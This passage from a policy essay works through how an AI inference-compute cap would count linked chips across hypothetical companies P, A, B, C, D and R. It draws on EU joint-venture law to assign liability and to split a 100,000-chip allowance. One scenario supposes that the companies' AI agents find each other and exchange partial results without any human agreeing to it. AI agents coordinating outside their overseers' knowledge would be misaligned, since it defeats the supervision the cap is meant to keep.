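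The regulator's total could also depend on which operator it starts with. Noerr's *Turnover calculation of joint ventures in EU merger control* explains that when a joint venture makes an acquisition under EU merger rules, its turnover includes that of both parents. Similarly, an inference regulator that started with B would reach both P and R, while one that started with P might never reach R. Without a link test, including R's 70,000 chips would bring the total to 240,000. The link test excludes those chips if R's fleet is separate. To find any fleets that are not separate, the regulator should repeat the steps for every operator in the system.

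Double counting is still possible if the other parent is also a partner in the project. Suppose D, rather than R, owned the other half of B. P's total without D would be 60,000 linked chips, and D's would be 65,000. Both totals include B's 20,000 chips, so their sum of 125,000 is 20,000 too high. The European Commission corrects for similar double counting when one parent buys out the other, by leaving the venture's turnover out of the buyer's. An inference regulator could avoid the problem by adding up a list of chips instead of company totals.

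### Changing one fact at a time

The table below starts from the trial rule's answer of 105,000 each time and changes a single fact.

| Change | Chips in P's system | Step that decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| A's chips join the project for one night | 135,000 | Linked work |
| D uses P's model only to serve its own customers | 60,000 | Linked work |
| D moves 6,000 of its chips to its own customers | 99,000 | Linked work |
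| Staff substantially rewrite every result that passes between P and D | 60,000 | Linked work |
| Nobody at P or D agreed to cooperate, but their agents exchange partial results | 105,000, unless the companies rebut the presumption | Acting in concert |
| R gets 51% of the votes in B, leaving P with 49% | 105,000 | Acting in concert |
| C gets the right to decide what its chips connect to | 105,000 | Acting in concert |

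If R has 51% of the votes, B no longer passes the 50% test for P, but the concert step adds it back because B still works on the project under an agreement with P. The same happens to C if it decides its own connections and chooses to stay. In this example, once the law covers both links and agreements, changing who controls B or C doesn't change the sum.

A rule that relied on agreements alone, without the control tests, would cause trouble if A joined the project. P could cite *Copperweld* to argue that a parent can't make an agreement with a company it wholly owns. The control tests would defeat that argument because the regulator wouldn't have to prove an agreement between P and its own subsidiary. The regulator could also use them to identify whose records to request.

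The regulator has no such shortcut for D. If the statute covered only formal partnerships, P and D could sign an ordinary license and run the joint project on an unwritten understanding. The regulator would then count P's 60,000 chips and D's 45,000 as separate systems. It would also have to count them separately if the law required an agreement between people and the agents had found each other on their own.

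Rewriting results is harder to judge, because under Aguirre's definition only a significant change by a person breaks the link. If staff read and rework everything that 45,000 chips send and receive, the project will slow down enormously, and people will understand what is passing between the systems. A cap meant to keep AI at a pace people can supervise will then have achieved its purpose. If staff make only minor edits, such as correcting punctuation, the regulator should ignore them and count 105,000 chips.

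The price of D's license does not affect the result. Epoch AI had to decide whether chips that cloud companies use to run a developer's models for other customers count as the developer's. Anthropic pays for these chips and books all the revenue, whereas before 2026 OpenAI did not pay for them and booked only 20%. Epoch follows each company's accounts, a choice that could change its estimates by about 10 to 25%. That is acceptable in a survey of the industry, but a cap that used the same rule would count identical deployments toward different companies because their bookkeeping differs. Epoch also notes that a developer may be unable to move such chips to its own research, which is much better evidence of who controls them than the accounts are.

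### Who answers for a breach

Finding that the project is 5,000 chips too large doesn't settle who broke the law. P runs only 10,000 of the chips, and none of the other companies exceeds the cap alone.

EU competition law has dealt with a similar question about joint ventures. Dow Chemical and DuPont each owned half of DuPont Dow Elastomers, which took part in a synthetic rubber cartel. Dow argued that joint control gave it only the power to block decisions, so it could not have directed the venture. It also objected that a company with several joint ventures would have to be part of several businesses at once.

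In *Dow Chemical v Commission* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld Dow's liability. The evidence showed that both parents had actually exercised decisive influence over the venture, especially over its strategic decisions, and the European Commission did not have to prove that Dow was personally involved in the cartel. The Court answered Dow's second objection by treating the parents and the venture as one business solely for liability for this infringement.

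The Commission could collect €44.25 million of the fine from either parent. DuPont alone owed another €15 million because it had taken part for longer. Dow alone owed another €4.4 million, an increase meant to deter a company of its size.

If an inference regulator followed this case, R would not be responsible for B just because it owned half of it. R should share responsibility if its directors approved the contract that connected B to P's fleet, even if nobody told R how many chips the whole project used. R would have a much better defense if P's engineers had made the connection without consulting R. For a wholly owned subsidiary such as A, EU law presumes that the parent exercised decisive influence, so P would have to prove that it did not.

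D's position is different because neither P nor anyone else in the project owns it. D knows about its own 45,000 chips and perhaps the 10,000 in P's fleet. Unless someone tells it about B and C, it may reasonably believe that the project uses 55,000. Because P deals with all the others, it should have to tell D the full total before they connect. If P gives a false figure, P should pay the fine, although the companies must still disconnect 5,000 chips.

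Keep the Future Human applies joint and several liability to companies that create or host a model, not to end users. D would be covered because it hosts its own copy. But an inference cap could not exempt every end user, because a customer like the drug company that rents from both Quarry and Elm may be the only party that knows how large its system is.

Joint liability is less useful for an order to disconnect chips than for a fine, because each company could wait for another to act. A rule like the UK's for takeovers would settle more quickly who must disconnect chips, because whoever took the group past the threshold must act first. If D connected last, D would have to disconnect 5,000 chips. If C connected last, P would have to disconnect 5,000 of C's chips, because P decides what those chips connect to.

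Holding parents liable also raises the maximum fine that the European Commission can impose, as Wolters Kluwer's *50:50 joint ventures* explains. This would matter under a cap if the company that broke it were a new venture with few assets. Aguirre, however, expects fines to be too small to matter to large AI companies. The liability rules in *Keep the Future Human* would make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct.

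Aggregation could affect how those liability rules apply even when a system is within the cap. A developer could avoid strict liability if its model stayed below a compute threshold, which Aguirre would set at no more than a tenth of the cap. P's fleet has 10,000 chips, exactly a tenth of the cap. Counting B's linked chips brings the system to 30,000, which is too many for the exemption, so P could be strictly liable for harm. P would therefore have a reason to dispute its connection with B long before the total approached 100,000.

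### Dividing the 100,000

P, B, C and D would have to share one allowance for the project, as related companies once shared a tax exemption. A would not need a share, because its chips do other work. The table compares equal shares with the same percentage cut for everyone.

| Company | Chips on the project now | Chips running with equal shares of 25,000 | Chips running after a proportional cut |
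|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,524 |
| B | 20,000 | 20,000 | 19,048 |
| C | 30,000 | 25,000 | 28,571 |
| D | 45,000 | 25,000 | 42,857 |
| Total | 105,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

Equal shares were the default under the tax rules, but here they would leave a fifth of the allowance unused, because P and B don't have enough chips on the project to use their full shares. D, meanwhile, would have to disconnect 20,000 chips. A proportional cut would use the whole allowance, and D would have to disconnect only 2,143.

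However, a proportional rule rewards a company for connecting as many chips as it can before the division. If D first connected another 45,000, its share would rise from about 43% to 60%. The regulator could prevent this by basing the shares on the chips each company was already lawfully using for the project, or on a plan they filed before connecting.

The companies should be free to agree on a different plan. The simplest might be for D to move 5,000 chips to its own customers. But P should not be able to impose a plan on the others. It could otherwise use its hosting contract to make C take the whole cut, although other investors own 51% of C. The law should require C's consent, given by directors P did not appoint. Any cut to B's share should also need R's approval, since R owns half of B and gains nothing if P's fleet runs faster.

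Hardware could make the division easier to enforce. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre describes chips that need a license for each fixed amount of inference and stop working when the license runs out. A regulator could limit the project's licenses so that no more than 100,000 H100s could run at once. It could then reduce the system to a lawful size without waiting for a court to decide whether P, C or D was to blame.

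The chips could also require approval from several parties before they run. P and R could each hold a digital key for B's chips, which would work only if both signed. R could then make sure that B did not exceed the agreed plan, but it could also stop B's work on P's project at any time by refusing to sign. The owners would therefore need to agree in advance on when either may refuse.
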